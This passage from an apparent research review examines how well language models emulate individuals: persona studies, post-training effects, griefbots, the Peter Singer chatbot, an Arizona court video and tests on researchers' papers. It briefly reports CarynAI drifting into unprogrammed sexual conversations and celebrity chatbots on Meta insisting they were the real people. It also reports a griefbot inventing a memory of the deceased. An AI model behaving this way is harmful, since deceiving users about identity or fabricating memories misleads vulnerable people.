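There is less evidence on whether models exaggerate one person's traits. In the chat experiment described earlier, friends complained that a model overdid one man's emojis and favorite expressions. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test with 1,144 invented people, each with 26 attributes, including a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits. Eight models filled in a personality questionnaire as these people. The models that most reliably ranked people in the assigned order also separated their scores the most.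 Every model with a rank correlation above 0.9 produced a gap between "high" and "low" people with a Cohen's d above 6, and for Qwen3-32B it was 13.7.

Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with typical personality differences between human groups, which are 0.1 to 0.5. This comparison overstates the exaggeration, because "high" and "low" people are supposed to be far apart. If human scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4, so a gap of 6 is a moderate exaggeration and a gap of 13.7 is a severe one.

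The same traits and identities can barely show in a model's answers when a question doesn't mention them. When the models judged 131 ethical scenarios, the assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the differences in their answers. In written self-introductions, they stated the person's gender 89% of the time and social class 23% of the time. A questionnaire item about being talkative nearly restates the trait of extraversion, so a model can act out the label, whereas an ethical scenario requires it to work out what the label implies.

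When models infer traits from someone's writing, they tend to make the opposite error and drift toward the middle, as Di Cursi and colleagues found with their 125 Facebook users. GPT-4's average error on openness to experience was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for random draws from the general population. But its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of these users scored high on openness, so a model that rated everyone as fairly open would get similar results.

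### Missing information

A twin can't reproduce Rosa's love of camping if nothing in her record hints at it. According to *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026), the model fills such gaps with assumptions that are usually generic and sometimes stereotypes. Zhang and Ma's personality tests support this explanation. Twins run on Gemma-4-31B-it matched people's scores better when the prompt included psychological measures than when it had only demographics and answers to experiments on biased judgment.

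Models also fail to use information they have. The regression in the mega-study explained twice as much as GPT-4.1 did from the same records, and on Twin-2K-500 it explained 15.35% of the deviations, nearly three times as much as the twins. The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers how the records related to each question, but the records must have contained at least as much information as it used.

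Di Cursi and colleagues tested this more directly by giving models each user's true scores on the Big Five traits and asking them to fill in the questionnaire to match. GPT-4 used the scores well for extraversion and neuroticism, including for people at the extremes, and less evenly for the other traits. The three smaller models often drifted toward typical answers at one end of the scale or the other. Giving models more of a user's posts didn't steadily reduce the error. Most of these models are several years old, so newer ones may follow a profile better.

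*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini each person's associations with some images and had it predict their associations with others. The simulated people were more alike than the real ones, even though the model had each person's answers on the same task and no demographic labels to stereotype.

### Training that favors typical answers

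Training may also cause this drift by rewarding typical answers, since answers near the average keep errors small. If predictions correlate with real answers at r, squared error is smallest when the predictions vary r times as much as the answers. The 4.44% in the mega-study corresponds to a correlation of 0.21, so the twins' squared error would have been smallest with about a fifth of the human spread, but they had 63% of it.

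The twins therefore varied less than real people do, but more than the accuracy of their predictions about individuals justified. This helps explain why predicting the average for everyone was more accurate than using the twins. It also means that cautious forecasting can't be the main reason the twins were so similar, because a cautious forecaster would have made them even more alike.

The model's strong default answers are a better explanation for this drift. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), on a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.175 from those the same model gave without any persona, and by 0.252 from the real people's answers. Each person's record moved the model away from its default, but often not toward the person. Part of the larger distance is unavoidable, since human answers contain noise that no twin could match.

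Further training a model to act as an assistant might strengthen this default. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after such training using Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In almost every comparison, the trained version gave lower probability to the responses people actually made, whether developers had trained it to follow instructions, to reason or to interpret images.

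Models guessed people's choices correctly less often after the later training, so that training cannot have only made them more certain of the most common response. Greater certainty alone would not have changed how often they were right.

The average effects were small (Cohen's d between 0.07 and 0.14). But in at least one family of models they have grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base versions kept improving at predicting people. A builder who switches to the newest chatbot may therefore get a more capable model that matches human behavior less closely than it could.

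### Training that makes models agreeable

*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) argues that training a model to follow instructions weakens or removes negative human traits, so the model underrepresents people with those traits. A model trained to be a pleasant assistant has probably had little training in producing spiteful or suspicious responses. This could explain why the mega-study twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people can be trusted.

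The evidence for this cause is thinner than for the others. In Psych-201, the later training did the most damage in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason correctly lose human biases and shortcuts, which concerns correctness more than niceness. In Di Cursi and colleagues' study, one of the few clear benefits of reading a user's posts was that GPT-4 got better at representing disagreeable people, so it could evidently portray them when given their writing.

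Xiao and colleagues call training for helpfulness a plausible but unproven cause of sameness. They couldn't test models without this training because such models don't reliably follow instructions to play a persona. Among Ahn and colleagues' four datasets, the only predictions that varied as much as people's answers came from GPT-3, which appeared before developers routinely trained models as assistants. This suggests that assistant training may reduce variation, but the evidence rests on four questions.

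Even if later training causes part of the problem, undoing it would probably not make models emulate individuals faithfully. Binz and colleagues added facts about each participant to the prompt, such as age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. The effect on predictions was tiny (Cohen's d between −0.02 and 0.02), and it was no larger in models without the later training. It was negligible even in developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behavior. These facts may have added little because the transcripts already included the person's earlier choices in the session. Still, the result suggests that models have trouble using facts about a person to make predictions even before they are trained as assistants.

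### What has helped

The most effective remedy so far is to give the model the person's answers to closely related questions, as Kinzinger and Hartmann did with their German panel. Results on the policy questions suggest that this works better the more relevant those answers are to the new question.

Fine-tuning has a mixed record. Centaur, a model trained on experiments from an earlier version of Psych-201, predicted people's behavior better on new tasks (Cohen's d = 0.28), which is good evidence that later training doesn't have to make models less human. But learning how people behave in general evidently did not teach it how individuals differ. In the mega-study, Centaur explained only 0.20% of people's deviations when given a psychological summary, hardly more than the 0.18% for an ordinary Llama model.

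Ahn and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned on 170 social science studies. It explained 7.57% of people's deviations in those studies but 0.73% in 40 new ones. GPT-4o mini, without this training, explained 1.77% in the new studies. Training models to play characters didn't help in Xiao and colleagues' tests either. After this training, one Llama model was less faithful to its assigned traits and gave the neutral answer to 84% of the personality items.

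Some remedies work only for populations. *Mind the Gaps* describes a method that selects personas so that their personality traits match the distribution in a human reference group. The resulting population was about 32% closer to that group than one built from the best earlier set of personas. The method doesn't stop a model from misrepresenting a group's views or making its members too similar. To reduce caricature in free text, Cheng and colleagues recommend asking about specific topics. This is easy to do and fits their results, but they tested it only on simulated groups.

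Mehri and colleagues try to improve the description of the person instead of the model that plays them. One model reads a real conversation between a user and a chatbot and describes what the user wanted and how they behaved. A second model plays the user from that description. A third compares the simulated conversation with the real one and lists what the description missed, such as how the user reacts to a poor answer. The first model then rewrites the description. One round raised the average fidelity score from 3.4 to 4.9 out of 10, and ten rounds raised it to 6.1.

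These scores are somewhat inflated, because each rewrite drew on the same conversation the simulation had to reproduce. But Mehri and colleagues then trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to write better descriptions without the feedback. Its descriptions led to more faithful simulations than GPT-5.5's, including on tasks absent from the original conversation, and made simulated users less alike. The method has so far captured how people talk to chatbots, which is easier to observe in a conversation than what they would think about a new question.

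## Personal clones and griefbots in use

People already use emulations of real individuals to get advice, chat with celebrities and mourn. Makers rarely test these products on held-out questions, so most evidence about how well they match the person comes from users, friends and occasionally the person being emulated.

### A philosopher's authorized chatbot

Peter Singer is an Australian philosopher best known for his arguments about animals and global poverty. In 2024 he and Sankalpa Ghose released Peter Singer AI, a chatbot that Ghose built from Singer's writings. In his newsletter post *Introducing Peter Singer AI*, Singer told readers that the chatbot's ethical insights were "all grounded in my writings".

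Singer wrote to Ghose that an early version was accurate about his views but that his own style was more direct. He also objected to the word "delves", which he said he never uses, though the launch announcement invites readers to "Delve into topics such as animal rights". In response, Ghose changed the description of Singer's style and planned rules against words Singer dislikes.

The philosopher Matti Häyry, who knows Singer, interviewed the chatbot for a journal. He found its answers close to what he would expect from Singer but thought it avoided confrontation more than Singer does. Singer agreed, and said there was nothing it got "really wrong". The Inter-American Development Bank also asked Singer and the chatbot the same questions. According to its *From Digital Doppelgänger to the Real Philosopher*, the answers were very similar, though Singer thought the chatbot might be "a bit more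 cautious" than he is.

Ghose made the chatbot milder on purpose. He told it to always be friendly because he wanted it to welcome anyone curious about Singer's ideas, and he describes it as a portrait from one angle. But Warburton, in *Everyday Philosophy*, found its tone hectoring, evangelical and far from convincing. Häyry and Warburton may have seen different versions or asked about different things. Their disagreement shows that one reader's impression of tone can establish little.

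The verdicts on Singer's opinions are more consistent, and the best of them come from Singer himself. But he read the chatbot's answers without first writing his own. He has also published his main views many times, so a model could probably state them without Ghose's help. A harder test would use questions that Singer had answered privately but never written about.

Häyry also asked whether philosophers sometimes stand in the way of their own philosophy, and Singer (2025) answered in *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?* that they sometimes do. He suggested that Hegel may have missed the radical implications of his ideas partly because the Prussian state paid his salary. A chatbot that drew those implications might improve on Hegel's philosophy, but it would emulate Hegel poorly.

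*DigiDan's "Mistake"* reports that the maker of e-Schwitz saw a trade-off between fidelity and novelty. But making a chatbot of Singer friendlier makes it less faithful to him without making it any more novel.

Users in 100 countries exchanged more than 80,000 messages with the Singer chatbot in its first months. They discussed ethics and personal decisions, but also sent jokes and taunts and asked for recipes. These figures show interest in the chatbot, but few users could know what Singer would have told them.

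### Clones of experts and celebrities

Delphi, an American company, sells AI clones of coaches, authors and executives. Clients upload material such as podcasts, articles and recorded talks, and their followers or employees can then ask the clone questions. Consent is simple because the buyer is usually the person being imitated. Fidelity is harder to judge, since customers don't know what the expert would have advised. Clients can read the answers and object to them, but they also profit from a clone that keeps customers happy, even if it is unfaithful.

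A celebrity's clone can please customers while behaving very unlike the celebrity. In 2023 Caryn Marjorie, a Snapchat influencer, launched CarynAI, a voice chatbot of herself that cost a dollar a minute. Fortune reported that the company Forever Voices built it with GPT-4 and about 2,000 hours of her YouTube videos, and that it earned more than $70,000 in a week of testing. The chatbot was soon having sexually explicit conversations. Marjorie told Insider that it was not programmed to do this and seemed to have gone rogue.

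### How people make griefbots

A griefbot is a chatbot or avatar that speaks as someone who has died. Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (October 2026) described a growing market for them. *Can chatbots preserve our relationships with the dead?* (2025) names seven companies in the business, including HereAfter AI, Project December and You, Only Virtual. But Beauchemin's *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age'* (2026) reports a survey in which most Canadians said they would not use a griefbot after losing their partner.

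Some people help make their own avatars. Peter Listro was 83 and dying of blood cancer when his son persuaded him to work with the company StoryFile. Tikvah's *I Shall Go to Him* (2026), which retells the story from the New York Times Magazine, describes a producer in Listro's living room asking him to record stock phrases such as "I love you too" and "bye for now". Recordings like these give an avatar words the person really spoke, though the person said some of them at a producer's request rather than in reply to anyone.

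More often, the family starts making a griefbot after the person has died, from whatever material is left. Startups use emails, photos and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. Some add a cloned voice, which can make the griefbot more moving but doesn't make its words more accurate.

People can create a griefbot with a general-purpose chatbot. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a griefbot for at least a month. Seventeen of them used Doubao, ByteDance's general-purpose chatbot, sometimes alongside other services. They typed in what they thought mattered. One woman wrote a timeline of how she and her boyfriend met and fell in love, and a man supplied his friend's habitual phrases. Another woman told the chatbot about her grandmother's warm memories, youthful regrets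 and illnesses, but left out anything she considered a family shame.

Such a griefbot emulates the person as one relative remembers and chooses to describe them. If Harold Binney's daughter made one of him, she would include the grumbling but might forget the drainage.

### What bereaved users report

Li and Lan interviewed 26 people aged 17 to 40, 20 of them women. Most participants had lost a parent or grandparent, and 20 had used their griefbots for six months or longer. The audio interviews lasted 40 minutes to an hour each.

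When a griefbot seemed wrong, the participants usually corrected it and carried on. One woman told hers, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Others made excuses for it. When one man's griefbot of his uncle forgot things, he decided that this was normal at his uncle's age. Such excuses make it almost impossible for a griefbot to fail in the user's eyes, because the user can take its mistakes as further evidence of resemblance.

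The corrections didn't always make the griefbot more accurate. The woman who objected to the way her "father" talked also said she would gradually forget his stubbornness and sternness, because she didn't want him to be like that. Li and Lan found that users generally played down the bad traits of the dead and reinforced the good ones. Shaping a griefbot this way may make users more satisfied with it while making it less faithful.

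Li and Lan say their study was not designed to measure fidelity. Their interview guide includes a question about whether the griefbot resembles the dead person overall, but they don't report how many people said yes. They also recruited only people who had used a griefbot for at least a month, which excluded anyone who quit sooner because it sounded nothing like the dead person. They acknowledge that recruiting online may have attracted people who were already open to the technology.

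Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, watched 16 people aged 22 to 50 use a griefbot for the first time. Each participant chose someone they had lost and briefly described that person's personality and way of communicating. In one conversation, GPT-4 played the dead person based on this description. In another, it described the person in the third person, like a family archivist. Each conversation lasted about 20 minutes, and the order varied between participants.

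The participants knew that a researcher was relaying messages between them and ChatGPT, which took 60 to 90 seconds per reply. The researcher edited replies only lightly and rarely asked for new ones, so the conversations give a fair picture of what GPT-4 could do with so little information.

Many participants found the first-person version powerful. One said it gave her the closure she had needed, and another thanked her grandmother for keeping a promise to visit her after death. A third participant preferred the archivist because the first-person version was "almost too real". The archivist also seemed familiar to one woman because it talked at her without listening, as her grandmother used to.

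When a griefbot stopped being convincing, the cause was usually its wording. One man stopped believing in a griefbot of his stepfather after it used a greeting his stepfather would never have used, even though it had the facts of his life right. A woman said her grandmother would have called her "mija" but would not have used the other Spanish phrases in the replies. Manning and colleagues conclude that people cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct.

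These are some of the few published assessments of fidelity by people who knew the dead person well. They show that relatives notice small errors of style, as friends did in the chat experiment described earlier. They provide much less evidence about whether the griefbots reproduced the dead person's judgment. GPT-4 had almost no information about these people, so much of the resemblance must have come from the participants' own memories. For example, one participant wondered how a griefbot had thought to ask, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?", but the question would suit almost any affectionate relative.

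It would be useful to compare a griefbot with one modeled on a stranger, with the names and endearments corrected. Researchers could also have two siblings rate the same replies separately, to see whether they agree on how closely the replies resemble their parent.

Only the dead person could confirm whether some of a griefbot's answers are right. King's College London's *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* describes researchers who avoided this problem by making griefbots of themselves and talking to them. Someone who does this can say whether they hold the opinions the griefbot expresses, but not whether their family would find it comforting.

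### Comfort and harm

Many psychologists think keeping up a relationship with the dead is a normal part of mourning, an idea known as continuing bonds. People visit graves and talk to photographs, and a griefbot can look like a more responsive version of these practices. It is also available when nobody wants to listen. One of Li and Lan's participants told a friend how she felt about her grandfather's death, and the friend replied that what was done was done.

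A griefbot may also help with things left unsaid. Another participant felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. Talking to the griefbot felt like being forgiven. She knew the forgiveness wasn't real, but said it made her feel much better.

Whether that is a problem depends on why the woman is comforted. If the exchange works like rehearsing a difficult conversation in her head, the accuracy of the imitation hardly matters. But if she comes to believe that her grandmother would have said the same things, her comfort depends on a claim that GPT-style software can't verify. Her own remark suggests that it works like rehearsal, though the two are probably easy to confuse.

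The privacy that makes griefbots appealing can also be a drawback. *Communing with the Dead Online* (Krueger and Osler, 2022) describes people who post messages on a dead friend's social media page. They don't expect the friend to reply, but they know that other mourners will. In a private conversation with a griefbot, the bot replies as the friend, but no other mourners are there to respond.

The most common worry is dependence. One of Manning and colleagues' participants feared that she would come to rely on the voice, and thought her brother could get addicted to asking why someone had done this to them. A man said he might not like the person he would become if he kept using it. Participants mostly worried about other people becoming dependent, though. Li and Lan's long-term users were also wary of relying too much on their griefbots.

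Neither study can establish how often users become dependent, because Manning and colleagues' participants had one session each and Li and Lan interviewed people only once. Neither measured grief before and after use, or compared users with similar mourners who had no griefbot. Marketplace summed up Manning's results as positive, which fairly describes how most participants felt about one conversation but isn't evidence that griefbots help people recover.

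A more faithful griefbot could even make dependence worse. Li and Lan found that mistakes tended to remind people that they were talking to software, and a more faithful griefbot would make fewer of them.

Another worry is that griefbots change what people remember. A woman in Li and Lan's study showed her griefbot an old photograph, and it replied that the day had been windy and that she had wrapped her own scarf around her grandmother's neck. She couldn't remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the griefbot had invented it, and she could no longer ask her grandmother. The griefbot almost certainly invented it, since its only sources were the photograph and whatever she had told it.

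SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) connects this case with a November 2026 paper by the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward. Ward uses the term "mnemonic distortion" for the harm done when false material from a griefbot becomes part of someone's memory of the dead person. She compares it to reading a biography of an author you know well. Most of it matches what you know, so you trust the rest, but some of the rest is made up and you can't tell from the text which parts. A griefbot gives accurate and invented answers in the same familiar voice, often to someone whose judgment grief has impaired.

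Memory is unreliable even without griefbots. We imagine what a dead parent would say, and we absorb stories from siblings who may have got them wrong. Ward accepts this but thinks griefbots carry a distinctive risk, because the user did not make up the new material and can't easily check it. This seems right, since you can ask your brother how he knows about the scarf, and he may say that he was there.

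Ward argues that users who say they want only the feeling of closeness will get information anyway. A user who asks a simulated father about today's news comes away with a belief about what their real father would have thought of it.

Ward thinks the risk depends on how companies design griefbots. For instance, a system built on retrieval could show the original message behind a reply and flag replies that have none. But users might not pay attention. Manning and colleagues' archivist spoke about the dead person rather than as them, yet several participants immediately began calling it "grandma" or "grandpa". Nobody mistook the first-person version for a narrator.

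### A dead man's statement to an Arizona court

Stacey Wales used AI to make a video of her dead brother, Christopher Pelkey, speaking words she had written for him, for a sentencing hearing in May 2025. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot and killed Pelkey during a road rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021, and a jury had convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. Wales told NPR that she struggled to find her own words for the hearing but kept hearing what her brother would say, so she wrote that down (Michigan Public, 2025).

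Software produced only Pelkey's face and voice in the video. No language model decided what he would say, so the video was not an emulation in the sense used here. It still shows how someone with power over another person's life responded to a convincing likeness.

The figure in the video first said it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. It told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness and that in another life they could have been friends. Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video. According to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*, he felt that it was genuine and that the "obvious forgiveness" reflected the character he had heard about that day. He then imposed the longest term available, ten and a half years, although prosecutors had asked for nine.

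On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother, believed he would have said these things, and had written a script consistent with a statement of his read in court. The judges disagreed, writing that the video came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister" and removed the distinction between what a family believes and what the victim thought.

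The state's argument is much the same as the usual case for trusting a griefbot, which is that someone who loved the person made it and that it fits what the person wrote. That is real evidence, and Wales may well have been right about her brother. The judges objected that the video presented her belief as his own testimony. It even included the claim that it was "a true representation" of him, an error that they said no disclaimer could cure. They did not object to the genuine footage of Pelkey in the video.

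In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), Wales said that she had meant the video to sway the judge, and that the judge had mentioned it only once in about half an hour of remarks. She is prepared to read the same words aloud at the new hearing, before the same judge. If she does, the court will hear the same opinion of what Pelkey would have wanted, but it will be clear to everyone that the opinion is hers.

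### Consent and the law

Singer and Marjorie agreed to their clones, and Listro took part in making his. Most of the people that Li and Lan's participants simulated were presumably never asked for consent. The participants themselves decided what the dead would have wanted to keep private.

In the United States, the law on digital replicas is mostly state law and mostly protects faces and voices. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 added voices to the state's protection for names and likenesses. California passed two laws the same year. One makes some contracts for replicas of performers unenforceable if they lack a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The other requires the rights holders' consent to use a realistic replica of a dead celebrity's voice or appearance in a film or recording, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. Members of Congress introduced the NO FAKES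 Act in 2024 and again in 2025 to create a national right.

These laws grew out of the entertainment industry, and they fit griefbots poorly. California's law on replicas of the dead covers only people whose identity had commercial value, which excludes most private individuals. It also defines a replica by voice or visual appearance, so it would seem not to cover a chatbot that only writes, however well it imitated someone's opinions. Europe's main data protection law does not apply to the dead, although individual countries may make their own rules.

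The Arizona decision limits the use of such videos in sentencing in that state, but it doesn't stop families from making them. It suggests that courts will ask where an emulation's words came from before relying on them.

### Dennett's objection to counterfeit people

In *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, published in The Atlantic in 2023, a year before his death, Dennett argued that companies should not be allowed to make artificial people who pass for real ones, just as nobody may counterfeit money. We naturally treat anything that talks sensibly as having beliefs and desires. Counterfeit people exploit this habit, and if they become common, people will no longer know whom to trust, which Dennett thought would endanger democracy. He wanted heavy penalties for those who make or distribute them, and technical markings that would reveal them, like the patterns that stop photocopiers from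 copying banknotes.

Some celebrity chatbots fit his description well. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's platforms had hosted flirtatious chatbots of Taylor Swift and other stars without the stars' permission, and that the chatbots often insisted they were the real people. Peter Singer AI does not fit it, because its name identifies it as an AI. Dennett had agreed to the model of himself only the year before, and everyone who took the quiz knew that a machine had written most of the answers.

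Griefbots are a harder case. Their users know that the person is dead, and many made the griefbot themselves, so nobody has deceived them about what they are talking to. The woman with the photograph also knew this, but she couldn't tell whether the story about the scarf was true.

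## Tests on researchers' published work

Living researchers keep publishing, and each new paper shows how its author approached a new problem. A tester can give a model someone's earlier papers and compare its output with a later paper. Some AI safety researchers propose emulating researchers, so these tests are closer to that use than surveys are.

The results seem to conflict. In one study, models almost never applied a researcher's way of thinking to a new topic. In others, they picked a scientist's next paper from ten options about half the time, and did academic work that senior academics rated highly.

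### Approaching a problem from a new topic

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, collected 3,422 papers by 217 prominent AI researchers. They kept only papers with the researcher as first author, to limit the influence of collaborators, and sorted each person's papers by topic. They drew the test problems from the most recent topic and used the earlier topics, typically from about two years before, as the researcher's history. Because the topic changed, a model could not do well just by reusing the researcher's favorite methods.

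For 100 of the researchers, doctoral students copied out the parts of each paper's introduction that gave the background, motivation, approach and solution. Software did the same for the other 117, but it missed more than the students did, so the main results cover only the first 100.

In the test, a model reads about a problem from one of the researcher's newest papers and writes an approach and a solution. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then scores how closely the answer matches the real paper, from 1 to 5. A 3 means the answer addresses the right general problem with a very different method, and a 4 means it has the same core idea but carries it out differently. GPT-5-nano also scores how well the answer fits five habits of the researcher: the assumptions they start from, the trade-offs they prefer, how they argue, the terms they use and the methods they avoid.

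Each model answered under five conditions. The table gives the results for GPT-5.1, with the five habits averaged.

| What the model read besides the problem | Match with the real paper | Fit with the researcher's habits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.64 | 4.18 |
| Two papers by a random other researcher | 3.49 | 4.10 |
| Two papers from the researcher's earlier topics | 3.62 | 4.22 |
| Two other papers from the researcher's newest topic | 3.72 | 4.40 |
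| The real paper's motivation and core idea | 3.99 | 4.50 |

Giving the model a researcher's papers on earlier topics tests emulation best, because the model has to work out how the researcher thinks and apply that to something new. Papers on the newest topic can reveal the methods the researcher was using at the time. Giving the model the core idea reveals most of the answer, so the resulting scores show roughly how high scores could go.

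GPT-5.1 came closer to the real paper when given the researcher's own earlier papers than when given someone else's, but no closer than when given no papers. The appendix reports the same test for 19 models, with the same result for each.

Gu and colleagues take the gap between results with the right person's papers and results with the stranger's as evidence that models respond to who the author is. A simpler explanation is that the stranger's papers were less relevant. If the problem is about language and the stranger works on images, a model that draws on those papers will probably write a worse answer. Papers by someone else in the same subfield would have been a better control.

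Leakage may also explain why the models did so well without any history, since many of the test papers were probably in GPT-5.1's training data.

Reading the researcher's earlier papers did help a little with one habit. All 19 models got better at avoiding methods that the researcher avoids or criticizes. For GPT-5.1, the improvement over reading nothing was only 0.02 points.

### What the graders could judge

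GPT-5-nano's scores for habits are hard to believe. Under its instructions, a 3 is for a generic academic answer that any researcher in the field could have written, and a 4 is for an answer that captures the core of how that particular researcher thinks. GPT-5.1 should have scored about 3 when it had read nothing about the researcher, but it averaged 4.18.

Human raters were much harsher. Three doctoral students graded 100 answers per condition, one for each researcher. They judged that GPT-5.1 transferred the researcher's thinking in 2% of cases when given the earlier papers, and that Qwen-3-235B, a large open model, never did. With papers on the same topic, the figures rose to 4% and 1%. The raters judged more than half of the answers based on earlier papers to be simple imitation of the researcher's past work. With papers on the same topic, they more often saw a failed attempt to think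 like the researcher.

The raters agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43, where 1 means they always agree and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance. With this much disagreement, the difference between 2% and 4% is meaningless, but the raters are unlikely to have missed many successes.

A more serious problem is that the raters had no human benchmark. Mixing the researchers' own solutions in with the models' answers would have provided one. If the raters had recognized the researcher's thinking in only a third of the genuine solutions, the models' 2% would be weaker evidence against them. Each rater also had to judge the thinking of 100 different people, most of whom they presumably knew only through a few papers.

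The standard prompt also didn't name the papers' author or instruct the model to emulate that person. It described the model as a brilliant researcher facing a new challenge and offered the two papers as inspiration. A model that borrowed a technique from them was following its instructions, yet the raters would have marked the answer as simple imitation.

Gu and colleagues tried more explicit instructions with two small models. In the most elaborate version, the model drafted an answer, looked up relevant passages in the researcher's earlier work, and rewrote the draft to fit a profile of the researcher. This raised Qwen-3-8B's match with the real papers from 3.33 to 3.64. Its scores for habits also rose, but some of that gain came from the profile having the same five headings that GPT-5-nano graded. The closer match with the papers is better evidence that instructions matter, but the extra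 rounds of revision might have helped even with another person's profile, which the study didn't test.

Fine-tuning helped less. Training a separate copy of a model on each researcher's earlier papers hardly changed the results. Training one model on all the researchers' papers made its wording more like that of the real papers but lowered Qwen-3-8B's match score to 2.99. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues trained a model to imitate people's replies, it learned their tone but not their opinions.

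Papers are an imperfect record of thought. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that discussion with peers, revision and the conventions of the field all shape an introduction. A researcher may try four ideas, find by accident that a fifth works, and then write an introduction in which the fifth follows naturally from the problem. A model that matched this introduction would have reproduced the researcher's explanation, but not necessarily the thinking that led to the idea.

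Each problem also has only one real paper to compare against. The researcher might have solved the problem differently a month later, so even a perfect emulation would sometimes score badly. Survey researchers can measure this kind of variation by asking people the same questions twice, but nobody can retest a researcher on a problem in the same way.

Gu and colleagues conclude that current language models imitate behavior without internalizing how a person thinks, and suspect that the cause is how developers train them. Their results better support the narrower conclusion that reading two of a researcher's earlier papers doesn't help a model guess what that researcher will do on a new topic.

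### Picking a scientist's next paper

*MirrorMind* (2025) describes a system for emulating scientists and a benchmark, Sci-Twin, to test it. Sci-Twin covers 200 randomly chosen scientists from many fields, with 30 to 60 publications each. There are 16 questions per scientist. Half are factual questions about whether the scientist has worked on a certain concept. The other half give the scientist's recent papers and ask which of ten candidate papers the scientist wrote next.

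The paper calls this second type "style-based", but a language model rewrote all the candidates' titles and abstracts, so the scientist's writing style should help little. The questions instead test whether a model can predict what someone will work on.

The system stores each scientist's record in three forms: passages from their papers, summaries of how their interests changed from one period to the next, and a map of the concepts and methods they favor, with a description of how they reason. To answer a question, it loads the map and the description, finds the relevant period, and then searches the papers for passages that fit both the question and the period.

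The table shows the percentage of questions that two small models answered correctly with this system, with three general-purpose memory systems, and with none.

| Memory system | Facts, Qwen3-14B | Next paper, Qwen3-14B | Facts, GPT-4o-mini | Next paper, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 37.4 | 59.4 | 42.1 |
| mem0 | 61.5 | 38.3 | 67.1 | 41.7 |
| HippoRAG | 69.5 | 41.1 | 66.1 | 47.5 |
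| MemoryOS | 69.3 | 46.8 | 66.9 | 46.1 |
| MirrorMind | 72.0 | 49.3 | 68.7 | 52.4 |

The models picked the next paper about 50% of the time, well above the 10% expected from guessing. Access to the researcher's full record through a memory system added 10 to 12 percentage points. Most of the improvement over guessing came without it, presumably because the question included recent papers and scientists tend to stay with a topic for several papers.

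How much of that reflects the individual depends on the wrong options, because a model can eliminate options from other fields by topic. A second test in the same paper avoids this problem. It gives a model one paper by a researcher and asks which of ten sets of keywords belongs to the researcher's next paper. The wrong sets come mainly from papers in the same journal or conference and from works the first paper cites, so all ten are plausible.

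With these harder options, the researcher's record made little difference, so the models evidently predicted a researcher's next step mostly from the previous one. Qwen3-14B got 49.0% right without memory and 53.0% with MirrorMind, and GPT-4o-mini went from 52.3% to 55.0%. The test had 151 questions on 20 researchers, so Qwen3-14B gained six correct answers and GPT-4o-mini gained four.

*MirrorMind* also had models guess which of a researcher's past collaborators had worked on a new paper. Choosing among 11 people, GPT-4o-mini was right 24.3% of the time without memory and 57.8% with the full system. This improvement is much larger, but a model can achieve it by matching each candidate's expertise to the paper's subject, without emulating the researcher who chose them.

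None of these tests included a comparison in which the model received a different scientist's record, so some of the gains may come simply from having more text about the field.

### Two scholars turned into instructions

Deng and Liu (2026), in *The Relic Condition*, built bots of two prominent scholars in critical heritage studies, which examines how societies decide what counts as heritage. They did not ask the scholars for consent, because they wanted to test whether a scholar's reasoning can be copied from published work alone. They did not publish the scholars' names or the bots' instructions. The record for one scholar, whom they call Scholar A, consisted of 8 books, 8 chapters and 52 papers.

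The study looked for recurring features of each scholar's reasoning, such as how they define what they study, what evidence they accept and which arguments they reject. A feature counted only if it appeared in at least two independent texts or three separate arguments. The study turned these features into detailed instructions for GPT-5.4, including what the scholar would refuse to do, and did not fine-tune the model.

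Each bot commented on a real doctoral proposal, reviewed a manuscript, wrote lecture scripts and took part in panel debates. Three senior academics evaluated the results. One of them gave Scholar B's bot average scores of 4.6 out of 5 for peer review, 4.4 for supervision and 4.2 for lecturing. The lowest mark was for how well the lecture prepared for questions. In the debates, the two bots scored between 7.9 and 8.9 out of 10.

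The academics also judged what rank the work would merit. None put either bot below Senior Lecturer, an Australian rank roughly equivalent to a tenured associate professor in the United States, and one rated Scholar A's bot at the level of Professor. The most cautious evaluator went no higher than Senior Lecturer because a higher rank would require publications, grants and completed doctoral supervision, which no bot could supply.

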